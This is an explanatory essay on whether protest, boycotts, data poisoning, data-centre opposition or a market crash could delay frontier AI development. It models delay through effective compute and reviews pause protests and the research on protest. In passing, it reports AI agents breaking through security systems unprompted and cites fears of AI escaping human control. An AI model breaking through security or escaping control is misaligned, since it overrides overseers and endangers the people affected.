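# Can protest, data sabotage or a market crash slow frontier AI development?

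## The claim that resistance makes little difference, and the reply to it

Frontier development is the research, training and testing by which a few companies build the most capable general AI models. In the United States these companies are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI; in China they include DeepSeek and Alibaba. To train a model, a company runs very large amounts of text, images and code through it on many thousands of specialised chips, while an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. The company then tests the model, sells access to it, and spends the income, along with a great deal of investors' money, on the next one.

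Many people want frontier AI development to slow down or stop. Some fear for their jobs, some object to the power and water that data centres use, and some think that a sufficiently capable system could escape human control and kill vast numbers of people. They march, cancel subscriptions, spoil the data that models learn from, fight data centres in their own counties, or wait for investors to lose confidence. A common strategic argument is that none of this does much to change when more capable models arrive. Defenders of resistance reply that people who argue this way consider each act separately and so misunderstand how such acts work.

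### What frontier development needs, and what its opponents attack

AI developers need computing power, data, skilled people, money and legal permission. Computing power requires chips, data centres to house them and electricity to run them. Companies collect training data from the web, license it from publishers or pay people to produce it. Skilled people design the models and keep the training runs going. Developers must fund all of this years before profits arrive. Legal permission covers building permits, rights to use data and the absence of a law against training the model.

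| Form of resistance | Input it attacks | How it is supposed to work |
|---|---|---|
| Street protest | Legal permission, skilled people | Lawmakers restrict development; staff refuse the work |
| Boycott | Money | Customers and institutions stop paying |
| Data poisoning and data strikes | Data | Models learn from spoiled material, or have less to learn from |
| Opposition to data centres | Computing power, by way of legal permission | Councils and courts refuse or delay sites |
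| Hope for a market crash | Money | Investors stop lending and buying shares |

Data poisoning means putting material in potential training data so that models trained on it behave worse or wrongly. A data strike is an organised refusal to supply data. Axios' *Revenge of the meat bags* describes a one-person version by the novelist Robin Sloan, who now publishes his thoughts on printed sheets that have no web version.

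People who hope for a market crash are making a forecast, since they cannot organise one as they would a march. Axios reports that sceptics look to regulation and "market discipline in a downturn" as the two things that might slow AI. Activists sometimes argue the reverse, that a slowdown could cause a crash. Waging Nonviolence's *10 reasons to resist AI*, a 2026 essay written for the left, argues that if resistance halts or even slows the spread of AI, the industry's investments could "spectacularly backfire" and companies could fold. The essay gives no reason to think that a crash would cause a slowdown.

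Some resistance does not directly affect any of the five inputs. The Waging Nonviolence essay counts 68 American cities that have rejected or cancelled contracts for Flock's licence-plate cameras, and it praises the 2023 screenwriters' strike, which won limits on how Hollywood studios use AI. These victories restrict particular uses, so the companies that train frontier models lose some future demand at most. They can matter a great deal to the people they protect without delaying the next model.

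The strategic argument concerns that date and uses two terms. Delay is how much later a given level of AI capability arrives than it otherwise would have. Marginal effect is the difference that one more act of resistance makes, compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose residents persuade a county to refuse a data centre, and the company builds the same thing two counties away, four months later. The marginal effect on computing power is the loss of four months' use of one data centre. That loss delays a model only if the company was short of computing power in those months.

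### The low-effect argument

The argument has four premises.

1. Each act touches a tiny share of an input. It removes one subscription among millions, or spoils a few pages among trillions of words.
2. Developers can substitute. They replace a blocked site, a lost customer or a spoiled source with another.
3. Competitors continue. If one company slows down, its rivals at home or abroad reach the same capability soon afterwards.
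4. The money and the state support behind AI are large, so someone will pay for the substitutes and lobby against restrictions.

From these it follows that the marginal effect of one more act on the arrival of a given capability is close to zero.

The first premise proves little without the second, because even a small share of an input can matter a lot if nothing can replace it. The third premise extends the argument from a single company to the whole field, and the fourth explains why substitution stays affordable. An opponent of the argument therefore has to find an input that developers cannot easily replace, or a measure that affects all of them at once.

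Two well-known texts support the argument, although both defend a broader claim, that the technology itself is inevitable. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and went on to head Microsoft AI, wrote *The Coming Wave* (2023) with Bhaskar. Suleyman and Bhaskar defend something close to the third and fourth premises. They argue that three incentives drive AI and synthetic biology forward: geopolitical competition, financial reward and an open, distributed culture of research. They expect "scores of state and non-state actors" to race ahead whatever regulators do. They also foresee "bans, boycotts, and moratoriums", but in a chapter titled "Containment Is Not Possible" they call it "unlikely" that the world could really step away from developing such technologies. They find it hard to see how states or corporations could be persuaded to give up that much power on their own.

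The same chapter closes by insisting that containment "must be possible", so people who cite only the title get the book wrong. Suleyman (2025), in *FROM THE PAGE*, an excerpt from a later chapter, defines containment as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down a technology at any stage, which is much harder than delaying it. He adds that "decisions technologists and societies make at the source can still shape outcomes." Issues in Science and Technology's *AI's Wave*, a 2024 review of the book by Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, quotes him as writing that the wave "can be slowed", at least temporarily and in certain fields, perhaps through export controls, and that the extra time is invaluable. His later statements put more emphasis on choice. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, asks what kind of AI the world wants, and Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise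 of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience* reports his December 2025 pledge that development will stop if AI systems begin to threaten humanity. Suleyman thinks the incentives are very strong and is doubtful about bans, but he thinks the pace can be changed.

Mechanize, a company that aims to fully automate the economy, makes a stronger claim. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. They argue that each invention depends on earlier ones, so technologies come within reach in a more or less fixed order, and somebody develops each one soon after. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same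 day. By the essay's estimate, the computing power for a GPT-4-level model became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Barnett and colleagues also address two obvious counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They accept that Americans nearly ended nuclear power, but argue that coal and gas could do the same job at a similar price. They say cloning would take decades or centuries to give any country a competitive advantage, so a single generation of restraint is weak evidence against their claim. They think the proper test is a technology that gives quick, overwhelming advantages and has no good alternative. Their examples are nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to limit their spread, and strong encryption, which the United States tried to restrict in the 1990s under a policy that collapsed within five years. They put AI in the same group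 because it could raise productivity in almost every kind of work.

The essay concedes that barriers will "only delay the inevitable, not prevent us from reaching the valley floor." That concession matters more than the title to a reader asking about dates, because an inevitable technology can still arrive ten years late. The cases of simultaneous invention give limited evidence about timing. Hans von Ohain reportedly first ran his jet engine in March 1937 and Frank Whittle ran his in April, so stopping either man would have delayed the jet engine by about a month. Such cases support the third premise well, but they don't show what happens when every rival loses the same input at once.

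### The reply

The reply also has four premises.

1. Effects add up. Nobody proposes to slow AI with one act, and many acts together can remove more than developers can replace.
2. Norms and laws change. An act that takes nothing from any input can still shift what staff, investors and lawmakers will accept, and a national law binds every developer in the country.
3. Timing matters. A delay that ends is still a delay, and it leaves more time for safety research and legislation.
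4. Inevitability is itself a claim that serves the industry. People who believe it do not resist, and so help to make it true.

If these premises are right, the visible effect of a single act is a poor measure of what resistance can do.

The first premise is partly about thresholds. If a council will reject a data centre once 500 residents object, and 700 do, no single objection was necessary, but together they stopped the project. A resident who doesn't know how many others will object, and who sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that her objection will be decisive, should credit it with a thousandth of the result. A defender of the low-effect argument can accept this and reply that the company will build elsewhere. Combined objections therefore slow AI development only where opposition grows faster than developers find substitutes. Whether it does is a factual question, and the answer differs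 from one input to another.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace 2022) makes the fullest case for the second premise. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argues that much coordination happens without the kind of world treaty people picture, and despair of, because every party has a reason to break it. For example, many people find Victorian dress handsome, but hardly anyone wears it in the street because it would be odd. Norms of polite speech spread partly because people fear punishment for failing to enforce them, and may persist even when few accept the reasons behind them. She argues that broad condemnation of AI progress could work the same way and "trickle into myriad decisions: job choices, lab policies, national laws."

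Opinion did shift among people who worry about AI risk. A later commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Let's think about slowing down AI* recalled a "pretty large shift" in strategy around the time Grace published it, with slowing AI becoming a much more common aim, but complained that much of the effort since had been too rhetorical. PauseAI, a campaign group that demonstrates for a halt to the training of the most powerful models, is part of the same trend. *What if we just didn't build AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts PauseAI in a "concerned minority" who ask why anyone must build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do more or less any mental work) before they are far more confident that it is safe. *The AGI Awakeness valley of doom*, from the same forum, describes how public anger could affect the pace of development. In its account, outrage at many separate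 harms forms a coalition, open support for AI companies becomes politically damaging, and regulation follows, provided that governments do not come to see AI as an existential race against rival states.

Grace argues that the race is less fixed than the third premise of the low-effect argument implies. In her game, two players each choose to build or to pass. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 from the other. Under these rules, building is always the better move. She then adds a 50 per cent chance that any building destroys 10 units for everyone. Now a lone builder expects to lose 1 and the player who passed expects to lose 10. If both build, each expects to lose 6, and if both pass, neither loses anything. Each player's best move is now to copy the other, so if each expects the other to pass, neither has a reason to build.

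The result depends heavily on how dangerous the players think building is. With Grace's payoffs, building is the better choice whatever the other side does if the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent. The machine-learning researchers in the survey she cites gave a median estimate of 5 to 10 per cent, which makes the situation look like an ordinary arms race. But she notes that her numbers are invented and that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of the research. If that loss is set at 1,000 units, the threshold drops below 1 per cent. This gives the reply a reason to think that rivals' conduct depends partly on their beliefs, which protest and argument might influence. The model cannot show whether company executives and governments weigh the danger as Grace's players do.

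Grace suspects that people treat any nonzero force as if it were infinite, and so dismiss any delay that cannot last forever. She argues that economic incentives are often weak in practice. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year in that period. This eleven-year delay happened without anyone trying to stop penicillin, so a strong commercial motive does not guarantee speed. The parallel with AI is loose because, unlike with penicillin, investors have already committed large sums to it.

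The fourth premise is the most political. The Waging Nonviolence essay calls inevitability one of two "bluffs" that companies use to coax the public into complacency; the other is the promise that AI will benefit humanity. Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting software engineers to "accelerate the inevitable". Their interest in the claim does not make it false, and other critics dispute the reasoning instead. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects total determinism and maintains that societies can choose to develop some technologies before others. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, grants that humanity is not currently a very coordinated agent, but objects that Mechanize's argument leaves out the possibility that it could become one. An older MIT Technology Review essay, *Prophets of Inevitability*, gives the example of household refrigerators, which might have burned natural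 gas. It attributes their use of electric motors to the electric power industry's influence over consumers' choices decades ago.

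## How to turn a disruption into an estimate of delay

Campaigners usually count what they have taken from a company, such as a building permit, some thousands of subscriptions or a few points off its share price. Judging whether such a loss slows frontier development requires converting it into days or months of delay. The most convenient measure for this is effective compute, which is the computing power a company uses in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Anson Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, explains these algorithmic gains in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If a company learns to reach a given capability with half the training compute, its effective compute doubles even if it buys no new chips. Effective compute grows many times over each year, so we can measure a loss by how long effective compute takes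 to grow back.

### The five steps

1. Name the input. Lost money matters here only through the chips, people and data it would have bought.
2. Estimate the share of that input lost, *f*.
3. Estimate how much of the loss developers replace, *r*, by moving, buying elsewhere or taking resources from other work.
4. Decide whether the loss is a one-off cut or a growth cut. After a one-off cut, the input grows at its old rate from a lower level. After a growth cut, it grows more slowly for as long as the restriction lasts.
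5. Estimate how likely the effect is, and multiply the delay by that probability.

### One-off cuts

Suppose effective compute grows by a factor *G* each year. An act removes a share *f* and developers replace a share *r* of what they lost, so they keep 1 − *f*(1 − *r*) of what they would have had. The delay *d* is the number of years that growth needs to restore the rest:

(1 − *f*(1 − *r*)) × *G*^*d* = 1

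Taking natural logarithms and rearranging gives

*d* = ln(1 / (1 − *f*(1 − *r*))) / ln *G*

If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, *G* is 15. If developers replace nothing, a 10 per cent cut then delays them by about 14 days. A 50 per cent cut delays them by about 93 days, because that is how long effective compute takes to double at this rate. Very large cuts cause disproportionately long delays, with a 90 per cent cut causing one of about 310 days. If a company replaces four-fifths of a 10 per cent loss, the delay falls to under three days.

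The formula assumes that the company never makes up for what it lost. If the company is refused permission for a data centre but builds it elsewhere a few months later, only the models trained in the meantime are delayed.

The estimate depends heavily on whether *f* is a share of one company's computing capacity or of the world's. If OpenAI lost a data centre with the power of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit of AI computing capacity, the loss could be measured against either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI could use about 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so it would lose just under 6 per cent of its own capacity, a delay of about eight days. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 12 to 16 million were in operation worldwide at that time, and that five leading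 developers together probably used less than half of them. If OpenAI can outbid other users for their chips, *f* is a share of the world's stock and the delay is about a day.

Companies can also shift computing power between uses. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the other half to serve customers. If a company with that split lost 10 per cent of its chips, it could make customers wait and protect its research completely. If it protected service to customers instead, it would lose 20 per cent of its research compute, and the delay would be about 30 days. The size of the loss alone is not enough to tell where in that range the delay would fall.

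### Growth cuts

Suppose a restriction halves the yearly growth of compute from 5x to 2.5x, while algorithms keep improving threefold a year. Effective compute then grows 7.5x a year instead of 15x, and progress runs at ln 7.5 / ln 15, or about 74 per cent, of its old speed. After two years, developers have made about a year and a half's worth of progress at the old speed, so they are about six months behind. They reach the capability they would have had at the two-year mark about eight months late, because they cover the remaining distance at the lower speed.

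Halving the growth factor has the same effect as removing half of the compute again every year. A one-off loss of half the compute delays development by 93 days, while halving the growth factor adds 93 days of delay every year until somebody lifts the restriction. A lasting cut in growth therefore eventually causes more delay than a one-off loss, even when the loss gets more news coverage. Reducing growth from 5x to 4.5x, which few people outside the industry would notice, adds two weeks of delay a year.

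A disruption that cuts growth can take a while to show its effect. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 2.1 years to build. A moratorium on new sites would let those already under construction open on schedule, so most of its effect on computing power would come after they had opened.

### How fast compute and algorithms improve

The fivefold figure for compute is more certain than the threefold figure for algorithms. Epoch AI, in figures updated on 5 November 2026, still puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020, and elsewhere gives a 90 per cent interval of 4x to 6x. If algorithmic progress stays at 3x a year, the delay from losing half of all compute ranges only from 102 days at 4x to 88 days at 6x.

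It is less certain that the trend still holds. Epoch AI has little data on the training runs of closed models after early 2025, and it estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025. The computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter is growing only 2.5x a year. Leading developers have outpaced that by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which they cannot do indefinitely. If two companies with a fifth of the world's AI compute keep growing a third faster than the total, they will hold about 80 per cent of it within five years. About a third of past scaling came from longer training runs. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense.

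Compute growth may therefore slow down without any resistance. If it was going to fall to 2.5x anyway, a campaign that capped it at 2.5x caused no delay. One-off losses, however, would cause longer delays than before, because a company growing more slowly takes longer to recover. With compute growing 2.5x and algorithms improving 3x, losing half sets a company back 126 days instead of 93.

Estimates of algorithmic progress disagree far more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses 3x a year, taken from an older study of how much compute models needed in their main training phase. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5x, with an interval of about 2x to 37x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of 6x, but its figures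 for different families of models range from 1x to 50x. Anson Ho's best guess in his Epoch AI essay is 10x, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 50x, and he admits that his guess might change from day to day.

At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6x a year with the amount of data and model size held fixed. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16x to 60x a year for "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model's capability. These figures don't all measure the same thing. Some exclude the later stages of training, and some include gains from better data as well as better algorithms. Companies also publish little about how much compute they use.

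The table keeps compute growth at 5x and assumes no substitution.

| Algorithmic progress per year | 10% one-off cut | 50% one-off cut | Compute growth halved to 2.5x: lag after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x (Gundlach) | 18 days | 122 days | 8.0 months |
| 3x (Cunningham and colleagues) | 14 days | 93 days | 6.1 months |
| 6x (Ho and colleagues) | 11 days | 74 days | 4.9 months |
| 10x (Epoch AI) | 10 days | 65 days | 4.3 months |
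| 50x (top of Epoch AI's interval) | 7 days | 46 days | 3.0 months |

A thirtyfold disagreement about algorithms changes the estimated delay by less than a factor of three, because *G* enters the formula through its logarithm. Mistakes about substitution cause larger errors. If an analyst assumes that developers will replace half of a small loss, but they replace nine-tenths, the true delay is a fifth of the estimate.

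### Where the simple formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that algorithms improve at a rate that doesn't depend on the supply of chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. An earlier study had credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations one at a time from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. They then compared designs across a range of sizes and found that the transformer, the design behind current language models, had a larger advantage over its predecessor when more compute was used. By their extrapolation, the switch to the transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against data account for 88 per cent of the gains they can reconstruct (measured in logarithms). If so, much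 of the seemingly steady progress in algorithms comes from a few ideas that bring larger gains as companies buy more chips, and a cut in compute would slow that progress too.

Whitfill and colleagues model this dependence by assuming that algorithmic progress comes from experiments, that experiments need compute, and that new ideas get harder to find as the field advances. They derive that capability grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving that growth rate halves the speed of progress. Their "half" is stricter than the one used above. It turns growth of 5x a year into about 2.2x, because two years at 2.2x give the same growth as one year at 5x. When they let the number of researchers grow independently, progress slows by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

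"Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns" estimates delays using OpenAI's own forecast of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. It measures capability by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. With the slowdown, a model that can do a month's work arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the same milestone slips by seven years. These dates should be treated with caution because they extend a trend in which task length doubled every seven months, and Ho and colleagues put the recent doubling time nearer five months. The more reliable finding is that later milestones are delayed longer, because more of the progress towards them has to be made after compute growth slows.

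The delays in the simple examples also grow if algorithms depend entirely on compute. Progress is then set back by the time compute alone takes to grow back, so the divisor is ln 5 instead of ln 15. A 10 per cent cut in compute delays progress by 24 days, and a 50 per cent cut by 157 days. Halving compute's growth factor to 2.5x slows progress to 57 per cent of its old speed, which leaves developers ten months behind after two years. The worked examples may therefore understate delays by about 40 per cent. But algorithms probably don't depend entirely on compute. In Epoch AI's essay, Ho points out that the experiments on small models support conclusions about runs 100,000 times larger, and that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute.

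Losses of staff or data need a conversion rate before they can be expressed as lost effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues derive one by assuming that companies spend each dollar where it helps research most. Under that assumption, if an input makes up a third of spending, losing 1 per cent of it lowers research effort by about a third of 1 per cent. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, so losing a tenth of all researchers for good would lower research effort by about 3.5 per cent. If algorithmic efficiency eventually falls by the same proportion, as their calibration implies, the delay is about five days.

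This conversion works for small losses, where companies can adjust. For large losses, the estimate depends on how easily labour and compute can replace each other. In one version of the model in Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, they replace each other easily. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they hardly replace each other at all, so progress is limited by whichever is scarcer.

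Lost data is even harder to convert into an estimate of delay. Ho suspects that better data accounts for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress, so damage to the data supply would lower the algorithmic factor. A fall from 3x to 2.5x a year would delay progress by about 25 days each year. That would be a growth cut, which is far more serious than a single batch of spoiled pages.

**AI now does some of the research.** If models speed up the work of building their successors, *G* rises as they improve. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this could keep progress accelerating with no growth in chips or staff only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, raised research productivity by 15 per cent. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using its Claude models while those models improved by 16 points,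 or about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain, but that the return per point is rising.

Past the threshold, a cut in compute growth could cause much less delay, because software would improve without new chips. In a simple simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automated software research, with 5 per cent automation in other sectors, produces runaway growth within six years. Whitfill and colleagues assume there is no such feedback loop, so their long delays hold only if compute remains the bottleneck. A setback before the threshold would still delay the start of the acceleration by the full length of the setback. The same percentage loss during the acceleration would cause a shorter delay.

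**Slowing only the leading company delays the frontier by at most its closest rival's lag.** If the leader loses six months and its closest rival was two months behind, the world gets the next level of capability two months late. Ho and colleagues found in late 2025 that the ten best models, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the frontier advances 0.55 units a year. That is a gap of roughly four months. Similarly, a national restriction can delay the frontier by at most the lag of the best developer abroad.

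### Small chances of long delays

The fifth step matters most for tactics that usually fail. Expected delay is the length of a delay multiplied by its probability. A tactic that is certain to delay developers by one day has an expected delay of one day. A tactic that has a 1 per cent chance of causing a one-year moratorium, and otherwise achieves nothing, has an expected delay of 3.65 days. The second tactic therefore causes more delay on average, if the 1 per cent estimate is right.

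The same comparison shows how likely a long shot must be to match a certain delay. A 1.9 per cent chance of a two-year halt gives the same expected delay as a certain delay of 14 days. An advocate of the long shot then has to argue that the act raises the chance of such a halt by at least 1.9 percentage points, and other people can examine that claim.

This kind of reasoning is easy to abuse, because nobody can tell from a single campaign whether its chance of success was 1 per cent. If the true figure is 0.1 per cent, the expected delay from the one-year moratorium is about nine hours and the ranking reverses. An advocate who loses the argument about probability can always switch to a longer halt, such as ten years or forever. Grace complained that people dismiss any delay that cannot last forever. People who reason from expected delay can make the opposite mistake and use the length of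 the hoped-for delay to excuse a probability they made up.

Double counting is another hazard. If a thousand groups together have a 10 per cent chance of winning a law, no single group can claim the full 10 per cent. A group's marginal effect is the amount by which that chance would fall if the group did nothing. A tactic may also backfire, for example by persuading a government to subsidise the industry. A 1 per cent chance of speeding development up by a year cancels a 1 per cent chance of delaying it by a year, so an estimate that counts only the possible delay will be too high. Past campaigns against other technologies offer some check on these probabilities, but they are few and differ from AI in important ways.

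## Street protest: how large it is and what the evidence says it can do

Street protest can slow frontier AI development only by changing the behavior of people such as executives, lawmakers, voters, or engineers who might resign. A march outside OpenAI's office takes no chips, data or money from the company, and training runs continue during it.

### Turnout and demands

The early protests were tiny. PauseAI formed in 2023, and in May 2024 it announced demonstrations in 14 cities before an AI summit in Seoul. ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024) puts the London turnout at about 20 people, who stood outside the government's technology department and called for a pause in developing large models. PauseAI's leaders said at the time that they weren't considering sit-ins or encampments.

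Stop AI, a separate group, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence and has used civil disobedience to demand it. KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reports three arrests for trespassing at a February 2025 protest where demonstrators also called for OpenAI to shut down.

Two hunger strikes followed that September (Thubron, 2025, *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices*). Guido Reichstadter, the founder of Stop AI, camped outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices and asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing frontier AI and do everything in his power to end the race. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, sat outside Google DeepMind in London. He made a narrower demand, asking its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say that DeepMind would release no more frontier models if the other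 leading developers also stopped.

Protest crowds grew in 2026. On 28 February more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, up from a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the summer before. PauseAI (2026) called the march the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. The marchers wanted chief executives to back a pause publicly, as a first step towards binding international regulation. The turnout figure seems sound, since Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* also estimates 300 at the peak. Pull the Plug, a newer group that helped organise the march, claimed 500 over the whole day.

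In San Francisco, Trazzi's new group, Stop the AI Race, held four demonstrations between March and November. The July march drew more than 200 people, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. They called for an international agreement that included China to stop training more capable models while leaving existing ones in use. Only dozens came on 17 September, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). The protesters asked OpenAI and Anthropic employees to quit and urged the city's mayor and supervisors to declare a local AI state of emergency.

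The event with the most locations was the 20 October walkout, organised by Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders launched in August. Local broadcaster WTXL reported that organisers expected people at more than 50 locations to take part. The organisers wanted a pause on new AI development until the public had more say over the technology, a share in its economic benefits and stronger safety protections. But an event with many locations can still draw few people. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported about two dozen people outside OpenAI. Students at Florida A&M University mainly objected to AI surveillance, a complaint that a government could resolve without delaying any frontier model.

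On 14 November about 150 people gathered at OpenAI, while allied groups held rallies in about 20 other cities. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*, an AFP report, puts the Paris crowd at about 100. The protesters wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were due to meet the following week, to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities. The same month PauseAI's British branch marched through London again to demand a pause. Yeni Şafak gave the turnout only as "hundreds", so it is unclear whether the crowd had grown since February.

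These numbers are small compared with those for other causes in the same year. "No Kings", the movement against Trump, planned about 3,000 events for 17 October, according to The Straits Times' *Across the US, ‘No Kings’ events seek to boost early voting*. News.at's *Landesweite Anti-Trump-Proteste vor US-Kongresswahlen* (2026) reports that the movement claimed at least eight million participants in March, about 27,000 times as many as joined the February march in London. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* compares its own campaign to the nuclear freeze movement, which brought a million people to Central Park in June 1982. The AI movement would have to become much larger to match that.

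Alarming news has evidently increased sign-ups to PauseAI more than attendance at protests. Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* relays Guardian figures showing that sign-ups rose fourfold after news in August and September of AI agents breaking through security systems unprompted. In the week when Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone, 681 people volunteered. Yet the San Francisco march on the afternoon of 17 September, a weekday little more than a week after his warning, was smaller than the one in July.

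### Whether anyone answered

News reports of these protests don't describe any company or government agreeing to a demand. OpenAI had not commented on the February 2025 protest when KTVU reported on it. A year later, PauseAI complained that the British government had produced no new AI legislation, "not even a consultation". Trazzi said in September 2026 that even the industry's leaders had asked the US government for regulation and been turned down.

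Hassabis came closest to giving protesters what they wanted. By February 2026 he had said he would support a pause in principle, which resembles the statement Trazzi had sought through his hunger strike five months earlier. There is no evidence that the strike prompted it. The statement also committed DeepMind to very little, because a promise to stop if everyone else stops has no force until the others agree.

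Opinion among executives and politicians moved further in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. On 12 September Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. Irreplaceable quotes both Sanders and Amodei on its walkout page, but they made their statements before the walkout and before that month's march. Their statements also followed the break-ins by AI agents, which would have alarmed lawmakers and executives even without any protests. The protests of the previous two years may have helped make a pause seem respectable, but the order of events doesn't let us separate their influence from that of the break-ins.

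Some companies may also be responding to activists with surveillance. Krištopaitytė (2026) reports that in September Anthropic was building a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists.

### How researchers isolate the effect of a protest

Social scientists struggle to measure the effect of protest because people protest most where support for their cause is already rising. A cause may therefore gain votes after a march that made no difference. Comparing places with and without protests cannot fix this, no matter how many other differences the researcher adjusts for.

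Some researchers use rain to get around the problem. Suppose two similar counties plan rallies for the same day, and one gets unexpected rain. Fewer people turn out there, for a reason unrelated to local politics. If the two counties later vote differently, the difference in rally turnout is a plausible cause. Researchers compare the day's rain with what is normal for that place and date, because rainy regions may differ politically from dry ones. They also have to assume that the rain affected later votes only by reducing protest turnout. They can check this by running the same calculation for days without protests. If rain on those days also seems to change votes, the method is measuring something other than the effect of protest.

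Madestam and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, applied the method to the rallies of the Tea Party, a conservative anti-tax movement, on 15 April 2009. Across 2,758 counties, the Republican share of the vote in a later election was about 1.6 percentage points lower where it rained than where it stayed dry. Democrats gained no votes in the rainy counties, which suggests that the rallies brought more conservatives to the polls without changing many minds. Rain on the day of the rallies was not related to how counties had voted in 2008, before the movement existed. The researchers also tried 627 other dates, and almost none gave an effect as large.

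They also estimated that each additional protester led to about 12.6 more Republican votes, with a standard error of 4.2. This estimate includes all the effects of a better-attended rally, such as news coverage and later organising, as well as any votes protesters won by persuading people themselves.

Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, studied Black-led protests of the 1960s. He used rainfall to estimate the effect of violent protests only, and found that they lowered the Democratic vote share among white voters by about 5.6 points. The standard error is 2.5, which gives a range from under one point to about ten. For peaceful protests, which seemed to help the Democrats, he compared counties that were similar in population and other respects. This evidence is weaker because protesters may have chosen counties that were already moving towards the Democrats. His evidence that violence backfires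 is therefore much better than his evidence that peaceful protest works, though people often cite him for both claims.

The table sets these results beside three other studies that use the weather. Effects are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Protest | Outcome | Estimated effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican vote share | +1.55 (0.69) | Neighbouring counties share weather, so the estimate is less precise than it looks |
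| Women's March, 2017 | Vote share of female candidates | +2.48 (0.64) | Rain did not predict attendance, so the researchers used a mix of other weather measures |
| Earth Day, 1970 | Favourable views on the environment | +0.90 (0.53) | Clear only among people who were under 20 |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic vote share | +2.7 (1.2) | Rain in most periods without protests also seemed to change votes |
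| Violent protests, 1960s | Democratic share among white voters | −5.56 (2.48) | Very wide range |

### What the reviews conclude, and where they stop

Özden and Glover (2022) reviewed the research on protest movements for Social Change Lab, a group that studies them. They had strong confidence that protest movements can have significant short-term effects. They had medium confidence that protest can shift voting by 2 to 5 per cent and public opinion by up to 10 per cent. They had low confidence that it can influence policy or policymakers' beliefs, because the studies were few or disagreed with each other. The evidence is therefore weakest on policy, which matters most for AI because a pause would need new law or a treaty.

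Critics objected that Özden and Glover rated their confidence by counting supportive studies, a method that would eventually seem to confirm any claim if researchers ran enough studies and published only those that happened to support it. Özden replied that they had also looked for contrary results, and that all five sound studies on voting found a positive effect in at least some settings.

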